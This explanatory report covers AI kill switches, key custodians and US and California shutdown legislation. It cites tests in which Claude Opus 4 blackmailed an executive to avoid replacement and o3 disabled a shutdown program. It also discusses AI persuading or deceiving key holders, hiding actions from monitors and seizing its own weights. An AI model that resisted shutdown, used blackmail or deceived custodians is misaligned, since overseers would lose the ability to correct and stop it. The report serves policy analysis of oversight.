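An AI system might instead persuade the key holder to release the key. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Unlike a donor, a key holder who releases a key improperly breaks several rules and may need a colleague's agreement. The study doesn't show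 how many key holders would give in, but its results make it unwise to let them hold open-ended conversations with the system whose key they keep.

An AI system could also put pressure on a key custodian. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models at a fictional company, where they read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options and said it knew of no such case in real use. Still, having a secret makes a custodian easier to blackmail, whether the threat comes from a person or an AI system.

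Even honest custodians with offline keys can approve the wrong thing. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each transfer with keys on separate devices. The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had altered the web page that showed the signers what they were approving. The signers used their own keys to approve the theft, thinking it was a routine transfer.

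An AI system that writes software for its developer might be able to alter a licence request in the same way. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that today's most advanced models already write their own internal code. Custodians therefore need to check what they are about to sign, using a device that the system did not help program.

### Systems without a lock

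A lock affects only the systems that have it. GLM-5.3 and other models with published weights have none, and their developers can't recall the copies. The agents of Spore.fun held their own keys by design, so no human custodian could withhold the keys. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point makes a broader objection in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. She says that AI runs in data centres and on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

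Many organisations can't promptly stop even the agents they run themselves. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from taking new requests, cut off its users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps in proportion to the danger.

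Incidents that would justify an order include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could then inspect its records and premises. Officials would have no direct access to its servers and no universal switch, so the bill would not create a master key that someone could steal.

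Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill relies on the company to obey an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the maximum fine for defying one at $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that on an average day, so a large developer might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to switch off its main product.

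The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. GPT-4 might have fallen below the computing limit, since RAND cites a figure of $78 million for it. A company that publishes its weights for free could fall below the earnings limit.

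The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it either. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and that a system is covered only if it is offered to outsiders. The Hugging Face breach began in a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Critics object to the government's power to issue these orders. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop a cyberattack quickly. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses built around the model. Frazier (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously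 unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The Act's list of triggers answers part of this, but "pursuing a goal its developer never intended" could describe a minor bug as well as a catastrophe, so much would depend on the requirement that orders be proportionate.

### Other federal proposals

The Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent instead of a normal vote, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a committee to study the risks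 first. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

None of these bills has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas final legislation would include.

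The next Congress looks more favourable. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. A shutdown law would probably need either his support or many Republican votes.

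### California's plan for emergency shutdowns

California may act first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order telling officials and outside experts to study the idea again and report by 16 November. The order didn't require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

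The resulting recommendations go further than the vetoed bill, because they would let the state order a shutdown as well as require developers to be able to carry one out. Companies would have to write shutdown procedures and have them verified, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state could use its power when a company refuses to contain a system. The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

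UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes safeguards against misuse of the shutdown power. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger had passed and investigate afterwards. A court is probably a better check on an official's decision than a second key holder from the same agency.

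Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, welcomes a further requirement that a company's own AI must not be able to compromise its kill switch. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown, but the model disabled the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. The program was an ordinary file that the model could edit. A power supply that the model can't control, or a licence that someone else has to sign, would be harder to sabotage.

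The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That is unlikely because, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January.

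In the meantime, Newsom plans another executive order so that state agencies can start preparing for future laws. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Congress could still override a California law, but the latest outline of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on AI oversight, would override only weaker state rules.
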